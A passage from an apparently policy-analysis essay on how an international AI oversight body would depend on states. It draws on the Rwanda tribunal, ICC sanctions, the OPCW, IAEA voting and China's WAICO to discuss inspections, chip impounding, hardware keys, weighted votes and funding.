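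These facts mattered, and the judges had not seen them the first time. Three of the judges who had ordered the release also took part in the review, and none of them dissented. But the way they admitted the evidence looks odd. The tribunal's rules allowed a review only on facts that the prosecutor had not known and could not have found with reasonable effort. Del Ponte's deputy had asked an American ambassador to press Cameroon, so her office must have known about Cameroon's reluctance. The judges relaxed the rule, citing "wholly exceptional circumstances" and the risk of a miscarriage of justice. Rwanda's threat may have had nothing to do with it, but the judges might have enforced the rule if the defendant's accusers had had no hold over the tribunal.

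Rwanda's influence is easier to see in the cases the tribunal never brought. None of the 93 people it indicted came from the Rwandan Patriotic Front, which had won the civil war. Del Ponte, the tribunal's prosecutor, opened an investigation into killings by the Front. In 2002 Rwanda introduced travel rules that stopped witnesses from reaching Arusha, which halted genocide trials. The Security Council replaced Del Ponte as the tribunal's prosecutor the following year. The official reason was that one person could no longer serve as prosecutor for two tribunals, but Del Ponte blamed Rwandan pressure. The new prosecutor passed a single case against members of the Front to Rwanda's courts, which convicted two junior officers and acquitted two senior ones.

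The tribunal's defenders can say that the genocide was by far the largest crime and that the tribunal had limited time and money. They can also point to its 14 acquittals. A tribunal that simply did what Rwanda wanted would not have cleared former ministers and officers whom Rwandan officials still regard as guilty. Rwanda seems to have had much more influence over which cases reached the judges than over how the judges decided them.

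### Acquitted men in a house in Niger

The tribunal still needed states after its cases were over. Some of the men it had acquitted, and others who had finished their sentences, were afraid to return to Rwanda, and no other country would take them. They lived for years in a safe house in Arusha without residence permits. In November 2021 the UN signed an agreement with Niger to take them, and eight men flew there in December. Journalists for Justice reports that on 27 December Niger revoked the agreement, ordered the men to leave and took their documents. Niger said it had acted on Rwanda's concerns, according to Club of Mozambique, and now says it was misled about the men, according to Prospect.

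The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which has taken over the tribunal's remaining duties, found Niger in breach of the agreement and ordered its own registrar to bring the men back to Arusha. Tanzania refused to let them in, saying its duty had ended when they left. The IRMCT's *Decision in Relation to the Order to Show Cause* (2025) explains that the Mechanism could not force Tanzania to accept them. The Mechanism's statute obliges states to help with arrests and trials, but it relies on states' goodwill to take in people after they go free.

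The men were therefore legally free but in practice under house arrest. Three of them have died. Four were still in the house in Niamey in June 2026, according to Daily Maverick's *Genocide prisoners resist repatriation to Rwanda fearing for their lives* (2026). André Ntagerura, one of those the Mechanism has been trying to resettle, was acquitted in 2004. The Mechanism's financial help, $12,400 each for 2026, runs out on 31 December. Rwanda has offered to receive the men as free citizens and promised that they will not be harmed. The judge considered their fears "very general and speculative", but the men call Rwanda's promises worthless and refuse to go.

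Turner (2026), a Montreal lawyer who wants the men resettled elsewhere, accuses the Mechanism in *The United Nations legacy of international criminal justice* of not trying hard enough. Turner counts 22 countries that have agreed to take convicted prisoners and only one, Niger, that agreed to take these men. The registrar approached 45 or 46 governments in four years, so there may be willing countries that nobody asked. But Turner also quotes the judge's view that African states would be unlikely to accept the men without Rwanda's tacit approval, and blames Rwandan interference for much of the problem. If Turner and the judge are right, Rwanda can still influence what happens to people the tribunal acquitted more than twenty years ago.

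### How chips and models differ from a suspect

An AI body would not have to find anyone a home. Several other features of a criminal court's work would also change if it dealt with hardware and software:

| | Criminal court | AI oversight body | The AI body's dependence on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is looking for | One particular person | Chips, which it can count but owners can move, and weights, which anyone who has them can copy | Lower for testing a model, higher for getting rid of one |
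| How it gets access | A state surrenders the person | It can test a model over the internet | Lower |
| How long it can wait | Until the suspect dies | Months, before a newer model makes the case out of date | Higher |
| What it owes afterwards | Liberty, a fair trial and somewhere safe to go | The return of property, and silence about trade secrets | Lower |
| How it learns of a failure | The dock is empty | It may never learn | Higher |

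Copying can work for or against the body. Suppose copies of a dangerous model are in five states, and each government has an independent 50% chance of helping. The body needs only one copy to test the model, but all five governments must act to delete it:

- chance of being able to test it = 1 − 0.5⁵ = about 97%
- chance of deleting every copy = 0.5⁵ = about 3%

A court looking for one suspect in one of those states would have a 50% chance of success. The real chance of deleting every copy is probably lower than calculated, since an unknown sixth copy would defeat the effort. Allies also tend to refuse together rather than decide independently, so the chance of testing would be below 97%.

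A suspect held in The Hague stays in custody even if his government changes its mind. Remote testers of an AI model don't need the developer to surrender it, but they do need continuing consent. The developer could connect them to a milder version of the model, and either the developer or its home state could cut off their access within a day, as Washington's export order did to foreign users in June 2026.

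The most serious difference may be how long each body can wait. The ICC issued a warrant in 2012 for Sylvestre Mudacumura, who led a militia in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and closed the case only on 12 November 2026, after reports that he had died in 2019 (The Rio Times' *War Crimes Court Ends Mudacumura Case* (2026)). The warrant achieved nothing, but a government has many chances to fall or change its mind in 14 years. If the chance of that were 10% each year, it would be about 77% over 14 years (1 − 0.9¹⁴) and about 5% over six months. A government that wants to protect a training run therefore only has to hold out briefly, which it can do by promising full cooperation and acting slowly.

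Everyone knew that Putin was in Mongolia, so the judges could rule on what Mongolia had done, and Mongolia had to defend itself in public. A state that hides a training run faces no such pressure to explain itself. The court has usually identified the person it wants and needs to get hold of them, whereas the AI body might not know that there was anything to look for.

### Prosecuting a developer

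Punishment could wait longer than prevention, because a person who ordered a secret training run will still be around after the model is out of date. Suppose a treaty made it a crime to order an undeclared training run above the limit, and a company's chief executive did so in her own country. Under complementarity, that country would handle the case first. If it investigated briefly and cleared her, an international court could take over only by showing that the investigation was a sham. To show that, the court would probably need the company's logs and its engineers' testimony, all of which would be in that country. It might then issue a warrant, but it couldn't try her until someone surrendered her.

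An ICC warrant might constrain an AI executive more than it has constrained Joseph Kony, because executives travel, raise money abroad and recruit foreigners, and she would risk arrest in more than 100 member states. The threat would be weaker if her company trained and sold its models entirely at home, especially in the United States or China, which do not belong to the ICC. Fear of prosecution would therefore be strongest among developers in smaller, open countries and weakest in those two, which matter most for overseeing frontier AI.

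A company is easier to penalize than its chief executive in one way, because it can be in many countries at once. If it has customers, offices and bank accounts in twenty countries, any one of those countries might be able to collect a fine. The international body would then not have to rely on the company's home state alone, as a court seeking a suspect often does. Pearce treats the ICC's lack of power over corporations as a reason for caution in using the court as a model. It may be a good reason to leave individuals to national courts and aim an AI treaty's penalties at companies.

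Prosecution would also carry the risk that Uganda illustrates. A government that hosts two large developers, one state-owned and one foreign-owned, could refer the foreign-owned one to the court and open that developer's records to the prosecutor. The treaty could require the prosecutor to investigate both, but the prosecutor would have plenty of evidence about the foreign-owned developer and almost none about the state-owned one.

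### Impounding chips

Suppose inspectors have found the 20,000 missing chips, and the body wants to hold them until the owner proves it will obey the rules. The host state's police would have to seize the chips, as they would a suspect, but holding them would be easier in several ways. For example, the body could divide the chips equally among four countries, and if one government changed its mind, as Niger did, the body would still have 15,000. Keeping some of the chips would still be useful, whereas a court either has custody of a suspect or doesn't.

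The main cost would be financial. If each chip is worth $30,000, the whole set is worth $600 million. If newer chips cut that value by a third within a year, a year-long case would cost the owner $200 million, before counting lost business. If the body turned out to be wrong, it would have to pay compensation, which might exceed its annual budget. Barayagwiza's case suggests that it could also be held responsible for delays by others. The tribunal almost lost its defendant because of the months he spent in Cameroon's custody while the country's president was thinking about an election. A host state that disliked a seizure could hold the chips in customs, and the body might have to answer for the growing losses.

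The threat of such a bill would make staff more careful, which is partly good, but they might be careful mainly with companies that could afford a long lawsuit. Staff could avoid some of the expense by sealing the chips where they are, but the operator would still have the chips and could break the seals, as North Korea did at its nuclear facilities in 2002. Either way, as with inspections, companies in cooperative countries would bear most of the burden.

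### Holding one of several keys

A court has to persuade a state to arrest a suspect, who stays free if the state does nothing. An AI treaty might reverse this dependence, in Emerson's terms, by making the state depend on the body. Suppose the chips in a data centre would carry out a large training run only with a digital permission that several parties had signed, each with its own secret key, and the body held one of the keys. If the body did nothing, the run wouldn't start. If permissions also expired every 14 days, a host that expelled the body's staff would have at most two weeks of large-scale training left.

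How much power a key gave the body would depend on who held the others. Suppose the host state and a rival state have one each. If a run needs all three keys, the rival could block a harmless run to help its own companies, however fair the body was. If a run needs the host's key and either of the others, the rival could block it only with the body's agreement. The body would then decide every run that the two states disagreed about, which is probably the best use of a neutral party. The two states could still approve runs without the body by signing for each other. That might be acceptable to them but not to countries that had relied on the body to protect them from both.

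The body would still not have the chips. The host would have the building and the electricity, and its engineers could try to replace whatever part checked the signatures. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagree widely on whether secure hardware of this kind is feasible. If the lock stopped reporting without explanation, the body would at least know that something was wrong, so a host that broke in would lose some of the secrecy that usually protects a hidden run. A state that made its own chips could leave the lock out of some of them. China could do this with Huawei's chips, and the United States could press Nvidia to do the same, while countries that import all their chips would have to accept locked ones.

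A body with such a key would also need an undisputed right to use it. In June 2026 the Security Council could not agree on renewing the mandate of the Mechanism responsible for the men in Niger (Security Council Report, *July 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?* (Latif, 2026) reports that Russia, with China's support, was holding out for a closing date. Russia then claimed that the Mechanism had ceased to exist on 1 July, which nine Council members rejected (Γαραντζιώτη, *Εννέα χώρες απορρίπτουν τον ρωσικό ισχυρισμό περί παύσης λειτουργίας του Μηχανισμού*, 2026). If an AI body fell into a similar dispute, some governments might tell their data centres to ignore its refusals, and the key would then stop training runs only in countries that still obeyed the body.

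## Inclusiveness: which states take part and which decide

Governments are more likely to accept the body's refusals if they helped to write the rules behind them. The body's inclusiveness depends on which states may join, which can influence its decisions, and which share in its expertise and benefits. A state can be included in some of these ways but not others. For example, a small country could join and vote each year on a budget that others had drafted, but never receive trained engineers or computing time.

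Universal membership determines which states take part in a body, but not which of them decide. Nearly every state belongs to the International Monetary Fund, but members' votes depend mainly on the size of their economies, and amending the Fund's rules takes 85% of the votes. The United States is the only member that can block an amendment by itself, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey that draws partly on conversations with language models.

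Inclusiveness also differs from neutrality. Five countries could form a club, inspect one another's data centres in the same way and publish every breach. The club would treat its members even-handedly but give no say to a sixth country whose hospitals used the members' models. A body of 190 states could give every member a vote and still enforce its rules less strictly against the member with the most allies.

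### Why critical states get more say

A body that can't do its task without certain states has to persuade them to join and stay. Those states can ask for reserved seats, vetoes, extra votes or lighter duties, such as the limited inspections that nuclear-weapon states accept from the IAEA. Other governments may agree, because the body would be of little use to them without those states. These concessions can outlast the dependence that led to them. Britain and France still have Security Council vetoes that reflect their standing in 1945, and an AI treaty signed now might tie votes to each state's share of chips in 2026.

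An international body can also lose members by refusing such concessions. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, and Forethought suggests that it lost the United States as a member because developing countries would not accept weighted voting. That explanation is probably too simple, because the United States signed a revised agreement in 1994 that guaranteed it a council seat, but the Senate never approved it. So even large concessions may not get a critical state to join.

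Sometimes a powerful state accepts a real limit on its power. Forethought recounts that the United States could have built a communications satellite system alone in the 1960s, but wanted the good publicity of an international organisation, Intelsat. Under Intelsat's early rules, an important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without Europe, so the limit mostly disappeared.

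A critical state may also need a formal veto less than it claims. It can already keep inspectors off its own territory by refusing them entry. A veto in the council would also let it protect other states, for example by blocking a finding against an ally. Negotiators could therefore offer it strong safeguards for its own military sites without giving it a veto over inspections elsewhere.

### The IAEA, the General Assembly and two draft treaties

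The IAEA reserves seats for powerful states but gives none of them a veto. Its board has 35 members with one vote each. In practice, 13 seats go to states that the outgoing board designates as advanced in nuclear technology, and the conference of all members elects the other 22 by region. Approving the budget or choosing the director general takes two-thirds of the votes, or 24 if all 35 members vote. The 13 designated states could therefore block either decision by acting together, but they seldom would, since they include the United States, Russia and China. In November 2025 the board adopted a resolution on Iran even though Russia and China voted against it.

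Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote. In February 2026 they voted overwhelmingly to approve a 40-member scientific panel on AI, despite strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States lost the vote but gave up very little, because the panel can't make it do anything. Even if a majority of 97 states voted to inspect a data centre in Texas, they couldn't force the United States to let inspectors in.

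The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, would by contrast start with only the United States and China on its executive council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defends this by arguing that the two countries lead the field and that an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to approve. The council could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. All other states could join the agreement but not the council.

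The draft depends on those other states complying. It estimates that an American pause alone would last perhaps six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last a couple of years before someone else did. It would therefore offer other states security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, and impose economic sanctions if these incentives failed. Its rules would also affect far more than frontier developers, because nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A university in Brazil could easily own that many, but Brazil's government would have no vote on the limit.

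If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on superintelligence, has another draft treaty with a wider council. Its 15 members would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected by region. Each would have one vote, and eight votes could approve a challenge inspection. The ten elected members could therefore order an inspection in the United States or China even if all five permanent members objected. If the five stayed away, the other ten would still meet the council's two-thirds quorum. The United States and China seem unlikely to sign this without changes. Chip suppliers such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to win elections to get a seat, while Russia would have a permanent one.

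| Body | Who may join | Who decides | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | States that the conference approves | A board of 35, with 13 seats in practice for advanced nuclear states | Members can get help with civilian nuclear technology |
| UN General Assembly | All UN members | One vote per state | Any government can use the scientific panel's reports |
| 2025 draft agreement | As many states as possible | A council that starts with the United States and China | Members may get security and access to AI infrastructure |
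| If Anyone Builds It's draft | States that sign the treaty | A council of 15 on inspections; all members on the budget | Voluntary payments can fund safety research and training |

### Votes weighted by compute

Another way to satisfy critical states is to give them more votes. Suppose the four states from the earlier example, with 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the world's frontier compute, vote in proportion to their shares. State A has more than half of the votes, so it decides every question however the others vote.

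The treaty could also require three of the four states to agree. A would then need two of the others to pass a decision, but it could still block any decision, because B, C and D together have only 40% of the compute.

| A decision needs | Smallest groups that can pass it | States that can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the compute | A | A |
| More than half of the compute, and three states | A with any two others | A |
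| Two-thirds of the compute | A with any one other | A |
| 85% of the compute | A and B, with either C or D | A and B |
| Three states, whatever their compute | Any three | None |

A method devised by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik gives a rough measure of each state's voting power. Imagine the states supporting a proposal one after another, and note whose support makes it pass. Four states can line up in 24 different orders. With the double requirement, A's support is the deciding one in 12 of them, and B's, C's and D's in four each:

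- A's share of the power = 12 ÷ 24 = 50%
- share of each of the others = 4 ÷ 24 = about 17%

B has twice as much compute as C but no more power, so it would probably object. An 85% requirement would please B by giving it a veto. A and B were also the only states that could each defeat the body alone when it needed to observe 90% of the compute, so this rule would match each state's formal power to the body's dependence on it. C and D could then only approve what A and B had agreed or block it together.

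Real shares of compute would make the problem worse. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, so it could decide alone even under a two-thirds rule. Under an 85% rule, the United States and China, with about 82% between them, would need at least one other state. China could not block a decision that everyone else supported, so it would surely ask for a different formula, perhaps one that counted chips, since its share of those is larger.

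If votes were based on compute, states would have a small reason to declare their chips, because a state that hid 20,000 chips from the body would lose the votes that came with them. But a state could also gain votes by building data centres it did not need. Inspectors' chip counts would affect how many votes each state had, so any dispute over the chips in a warehouse could become a dispute about who controls the council.

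Forethought describes a trade-off between the main voting systems. Unanimity protects every member but slows decisions. Majority voting is quicker but puts off states that expect to be outvoted. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but leaves weaker ones open to exploitation. In a sample of 266 international organisations from the decades after the Second World War, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Weighted voting is most common in development banks and commodity organisations, where members can measure what each contributes. Security organisations tend to use unanimity, which would work poorly for approving surprise inspections because a state suspected of a violation could block its own inspection.

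### Which states should begin

Supporters of an AI body disagree about which states should set it up. Some would start with the United States and China, because an agreement without them would leave out most frontier AI. The 2025 draft takes this view. Its strongest argument is that if the two countries could not agree on a limit, inviting 150 others to the talks would not help. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wants to start small, but with the United States leading. According to Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, he called in July for a US-led forum of governments and independent technical experts.

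Chesterman and Hall, who were involved in the UN's AI advisory body, would start an agency with whichever states are willing. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as countries with both the interest and the ability. They write that the United States and China will be "indispensable in the long run" but must not hold up everyone else at the beginning. The agency would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help governments train regulators, but it would not license every model.

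A coalition without the United States and China would be a reasonable start for standards, since a good testing method works equally well whoever wrote it. It would be a poor start for inspections, because it could see at most about 18% of the world's AI compute. The founders might also find it difficult to admit the two powers later, because the rules would already be settled and neither would have helped write them. The coalition's best hope of influencing them would be its customers and the role of Japan and South Korea in making chips.

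Others want the UN involved from the start, because it is the only place where every country has a seat. Chesterman and Hall agree, and complain that Altman's article did not mention the UN. The argument is that countries affected by AI should have a say in overseeing it, since a model trained in California can put people out of work in Nairobi. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) similarly argues for a treaty organisation in which all states have equal standing, so that countries with advanced technology can't dominate it.

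The usual objection is that talks among so many governments are slow and produce weak texts. Chatham House warns that the UN's habit of seeking consensus could reduce an AI agreement to whatever the least willing government accepts. The Völkerrechtsblog essay suggests starting with a general treaty and adding detailed protocols as states become ready. This would get more signatures early, but the states that matter most for inspections could sign the general treaty and ignore the protocols, much as many states have never accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

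The three positions conflict less if the body's jobs can be separated. A willing coalition could write tests, the General Assembly could debate them, and the United States and China could agree on limits for the largest training runs. But a limit agreed by two governments might suit their companies, and the other states would have no access to the evidence behind it.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

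China founded an organisation while Western governments were discussing who should begin. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more soon joined, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were not among these first 37. On 9 November, Xinhua reported 38 founding members. One of them, Kenya, also backed the call that Norway and Finland launched in September, so not all governments see the two efforts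 as alternatives.

WAICO does not yet oversee frontier AI. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who reviewed the agreement article by article, WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include training, matching members' needs with suppliers, encouraging open-source work, and coordinating rules and technical standards, and none involves inspection. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved the first on 6 November, and Xinhua published the decision.

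On paper WAICO is very inclusive. Any state can apply, subject to the council's approval, and every member sits on the council. Members decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. If 38 states belong and everyone present votes, the arithmetic is:

- smallest valid meeting = two-thirds of 38, rounded up = 26 states
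- smallest vote that can pass a decision = two-thirds of 26, rounded up = 18 states

China therefore has one vote in 38 and no veto, far less formal power than it would have under the 2025 draft. Magliveras worries that if only three states had ratified, two could hold a meeting and one could carry a decision. One state could do that only if the other abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. Still, an organisation with only three active members would hardly be global.

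China will probably have much more influence than its vote gives it. It proposed WAICO, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among its members. SESEC notes that most of the other members have limited technical abilities, and leaves open whether they will develop their own ideas or adopt Chinese standards. In Emerson's terms, they depend on China because they want things it can supply and have few other places to get them. CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* argues that WAICO doesn't need to replace other institutions. If it trains officials and makes Chinese methods familiar, its members can promote those methods in more influential organisations.

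Small members of WAICO would have more freedom to disagree with China if most of the budget came from members' fixed contributions than if it came from Chinese technology companies. The council will set these contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates the world's mail, and can take members' wealth into account. It may also accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations if it decides that this would not distort WAICO's purposes.

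The United States, by contrast, has rejected centralised control of AI at the UN and left the World Health Organization and several other international arrangements. Chatham House describes its alternative, known as Pax Silica, as a coalition built around secure supply chains and economic advantage. Members gain from what they can contribute, so a country with chip-making machines is more useful than one with many voters. Chatham House mentions Leicht's view that such coalitions may eventually prove stronger than those based on shared values. They could also be quite durable without consulting countries outside them.

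### Would rival bodies be less neutral?

If WAICO later acquired inspectors, and the United States and its partners set up their own inspectorate, the two bodies could treat the same conduct differently even if each applied its rules scrupulously to its own members. For example, if one required developers to report training runs above 10²⁵ operations and the other only those above 10²⁶, a developer that did not report a run of 5 × 10²⁵ would be in breach in the first body's member countries but not in the second's.

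Each body would also depend more heavily on its leading member than a single world body would. China probably has more AI compute than all of WAICO's other members combined, and the United States would have most of the compute in almost any group it joined. A director in Shanghai who lost China's cooperation, or one in Washington who lost America's, would have little left to inspect. In a joint body, the other power could at least ask why a report had gone missing. Kelley found that election monitors were least neutral in organisations with many non-democratic members, which is a further warning for WAICO because it has quite a few such members.

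But two bodies might be better than one in some ways. Each would have a strong incentive to expose what the other had missed. If a country belonged to both, and Chinese and American inspectors found the same undeclared training run in one of its data centres, few governments would doubt it. Smaller members could also threaten to switch to the other body, which they couldn't do if there were only one.

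These advantages depend on countries belonging to both bodies. A country that does is checked twice, but the United States and China would each belong to only one, so the inspectors with the most reason to be suspicious of them would never get in. Two separate bodies would therefore probably be less neutral than a joint one in overseeing these two countries, where neutrality matters most. The comparison is less clear if a joint body would have to give both powers vetoes, since each could then suppress findings about friendly countries.

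### What states without frontier compute can offer

Most countries have no frontier developer and few advanced chips, but they have other things that developers and governments want, such as customers. If a country accounts for 1.5% of a developer's sales, the company can probably afford to lose it, but twenty such countries acting together could threaten 30% of its sales. Keeping them together would be difficult, because any government that left the group would keep a model that its hospitals and businesses were already using.

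Minerals give some states a different kind of influence. Data centres need large amounts of copper, for example, and Chile is the world's largest producer. Withholding it would hurt Chile's own miners first, and buyers could turn to Peru or use their stockpiles. An embargo would also raise costs for every industry that uses copper, so it would be a poorly targeted response to one secret training run.

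Supplying energy and land may give a state more leverage. A host has little of it before construction begins, because the developer can make countries compete for the project. But once the company has spent billions of dollars on buildings and power lines, it can't easily leave. In the four-state example, suppose companies from State A had put a quarter of that state's compute, or 15% of the world's total, on rented land in a fifth country, State E, which had cheap electricity but no developers or chip factories. Hosting that compute would make E a critical state, because a body that needed to observe 90% of the world's compute couldn't do so if E refused its inspectors.

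Legitimacy is the one thing that almost any state can supply. A limit on training looks less like the work of a cartel of rich countries if Indonesia, Nigeria and Peru have agreed to it. How much their agreement is worth depends on who wants it. In the 1960s the American government gave up some control of Intelsat for the sake of appearances, but the present government shows little interest in a similar bargain over AI. China clearly wants broad support, and its competition with the United States may let smaller countries ask for more in return.

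Developing countries usually ask first for access to AI. Chatham House reports that many of them put computing power, training data and infrastructure ahead of rules of their own. Richer countries, too, have become less keen on strict rules because they fear losing access to the best technology. China is responding to this demand. Tsinghua University's CISS says in *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) that, at the conference where WAICO was launched, developing countries were also offered 5,000 places for specialised AI training. If the places were shared equally among only WAICO's 37 members other than China, each would get about 135, which is enough to staff a regulator but too few to build an industry.

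The Völkerrechtsblog essay goes further, proposing that advanced states pay into a technology transfer fund and that members jointly run a pool of compute. Developers that had received public money would have to share some technology to get a licence for a high-risk system. These measures would give poorer countries a concrete benefit for signing, but richer governments would worry about where the technology went next, and an open pool of powerful chips would itself need monitoring.

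Chesterman and Hall emphasise a more modest request, for help with understanding the technology. Most governments can't test a frontier model, so they are likely to import rules and tools that others designed. A country whose own engineers could understand an inspection report could question it, and could notice when a report about a powerful state was less detailed than usual. A country without that ability would gain much less from a vote on the council.

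Benefits can also discourage states from acting against the country that provides them. If one country supplied most of the shared compute, the recipients might hesitate to vote for an inspection of its data centres, just as Mongolia hesitated to arrest the president of the country that supplied its energy.

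## Ways to reduce dependence, and what each costs

A country that supplies the body with shared compute, money, staff or office space can threaten to withdraw them. A remedy for this dependence has to either give the body another source or ensure that the country would lose a lot by withdrawing its support. Each remedy can therefore be judged by which state could still defeat it and what that state would lose by doing so.

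### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first director-general. In May 2000 its members reappointed him by acclamation for a term due to end in May 2005. In February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign. It accused him of poor financial management, secrecy and destroying staff morale. Bustani believed its real motive was to stop him from bringing Iraq into the treaty, because OPCW inspections there would have complicated the case for war.

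The United States first asked the executive council to pass a motion of no confidence in Bustani. The motion needed two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, and got 17, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the whole membership, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. As in the later vote on Syria, abstentions did not count, so the dismissal passed with the support of fewer than half of the 98 states taking part. If it had needed two-thirds of those 98, or 66 votes, it would have failed.

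Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. He argued that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed, but the judges did not decide whether it had. In *Judgment No. 2232*, reprinted in full in Migalhas' *Afastamento ilegal* (2003), they wrote that the conference "felt bound" to dismiss him at the "insistent request" of the United States. They set the dismissal aside and held that members could remove a head for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body.

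The ruling cost the United States almost nothing. The OPCW had to pay Bustani's salary up to May 2005, plus €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs, so all its members shared the bill. He had not asked for his job back, and someone else already had it.

An AI treaty could protect its director better by writing the tribunal's conditions into the text and requiring two-thirds of all members for a dismissal. A single, non-renewable term would also help, since the director would not need anyone's vote for a second one. But members might then be stuck with a bad leader. *Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee, and that governments may reasonably lose trust in one who has done nothing a court would call misconduct. As a compromise, the treaty could let members dismiss a director without proof of misconduct, but only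 with six months' notice. A state that wanted to stop one inspection would then gain little by forcing the director out.

### Contributions, reserves and fees

Rules about dismissal would not help if a large contributor stopped paying. International organisations get much of their money from assessed contributions, which are fixed shares that members must pay. These are safer than voluntary gifts, because a donor can't reserve them for inspections of a rival. But a state can still refuse to pay. Under the chemical weapons treaty, it loses its vote once it owes two full years of contributions, which matters little to a state whose influence does not come from its vote.

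A reserve gives the body time:

- years the reserve lasts = reserve ÷ contribution withheld each year

Suppose the body spends $200 million a year, State A pays a quarter of that, and the reserve holds $100 million. If A stops paying its $50 million, the reserve lasts two years. If the treaty capped every state's share at 10%, A could withhold only $20 million and the reserve would last five years. The other members would have to pay the remaining $30 million every year, even when A made no threats.

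The body could instead charge companies a fee to register chips. At $40 a chip, five million chips a year would cover the whole budget, and the fee would add about 0.13% to the price of a $30,000 chip. The United States or Taiwan could still block the fee by telling companies not to pay it. But those companies would lose sales if other members refused to import unregistered chips.

### American sanctions on the ICC

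The body also has to keep its reserve where it can reach it. The United States is not a member of the ICC and pays it nothing, but it has put pressure on the court in other ways. In 2025, after judges issued warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor. Quell's *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025) reported that by May he had lost access to his email and bank accounts. The court's American employees heard that they risked arrest if they travelled home. Africanews' *US sanctions on ICC prosecutor cripple tribunals work* (2025) adds that six senior officials had left over concerns about sanctions, and that contractors and campaign groups had cut back their work for the court.

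Sanctions on judges followed. American companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed the accounts of a French judge, Nicolas Guillou, and Expedia cancelled his bookings even for hotels in France, according to heise's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a European bank may close a judge's account to protect its American business, even if the sanctions do not bind it.

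These measures did not stop the court. Staff worked around them (Quell, 2025, *Despite Trump sanctions, ICC staff and advocates vow to fight on*), and the court confirmed the charges against Kony in November 2025. But the United States went further on 9 October 2026 and placed the court itself under sanctions. It had already sanctioned 17 people and organisations, according to the sanctions law blog Mr. Sanctions (2026, *October 9, 2026*). The new measures cut the court off from dollars, American banks and American technology companies, and gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with it (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’*). Mr. Sanctions lists licences that allow some exceptions, including for pensions, telecommunications and business software.

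The main European defence is the blocking statute, an EU law that could forbid European companies to comply with the American measures. The Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the European Commission to activate it before the American licence expires. It might keep the court's bank accounts open, but it would mostly harm European banks, which would have to break either European or American law. The United States would lose very little. Canada, Japan and six European governments have told it that they strongly disagree.

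The planned US sanctions on the International Criminal Court may change the court's rules before the sanctions take effect. *ICC discusses planned US sanctions*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, says they take effect on 7 April 2027. The court can try citizens of non-members for crimes on a member's territory, and the US government wants to end that power. Diplomats told Reuters that member states had no concrete plans to amend the statute, but several said privately that members could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states. One idea under discussion would exempt soldiers on international missions.

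An AI body would be more exposed than a court, because it would probably test models on American chips and rent American cloud services. It could keep money in several currencies, own its servers and buy software elsewhere. These steps would make it harder to cut off, but its tools would be more expensive and sometimes worse.

### The seat and the staff

International organisations sign an agreement with the country where they have their headquarters, which usually promises visas, tax exemptions and immunity for their officials. The agreement discourages the host from interfering, since that would break a treaty, but it does not bind other states. The Netherlands, which hosts the ICC, has supported the court throughout, and the pressure on it came from the United States. The Netherlands also controls exports of machines that chip makers need, so an AI body in The Hague would depend on one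 government for both its offices and part of its leverage. The body could keep a second office elsewhere, with copies of its records, but it would have to pay for two sets of staff.

UNMOVIC hired nearly all its staff itself instead of relying on loaned inspectors. Doing the same would be expensive for an AI body. Fifty engineers would cost at most $6.5 million a year at the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors, but $25 million to $150 million at the salaries that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for senior engineers at frontier developers. The upper figure is three-quarters of the imagined $200 million budget. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn against copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, because it pushes people out once they have learned the job.

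If the body bans loaned staff and can't afford to hire good engineers, it will be independent but may not understand what developers show it. It could instead let governments lend experts to design tests and train colleagues, but keep those experts out of cases that involve their own country or its rivals.

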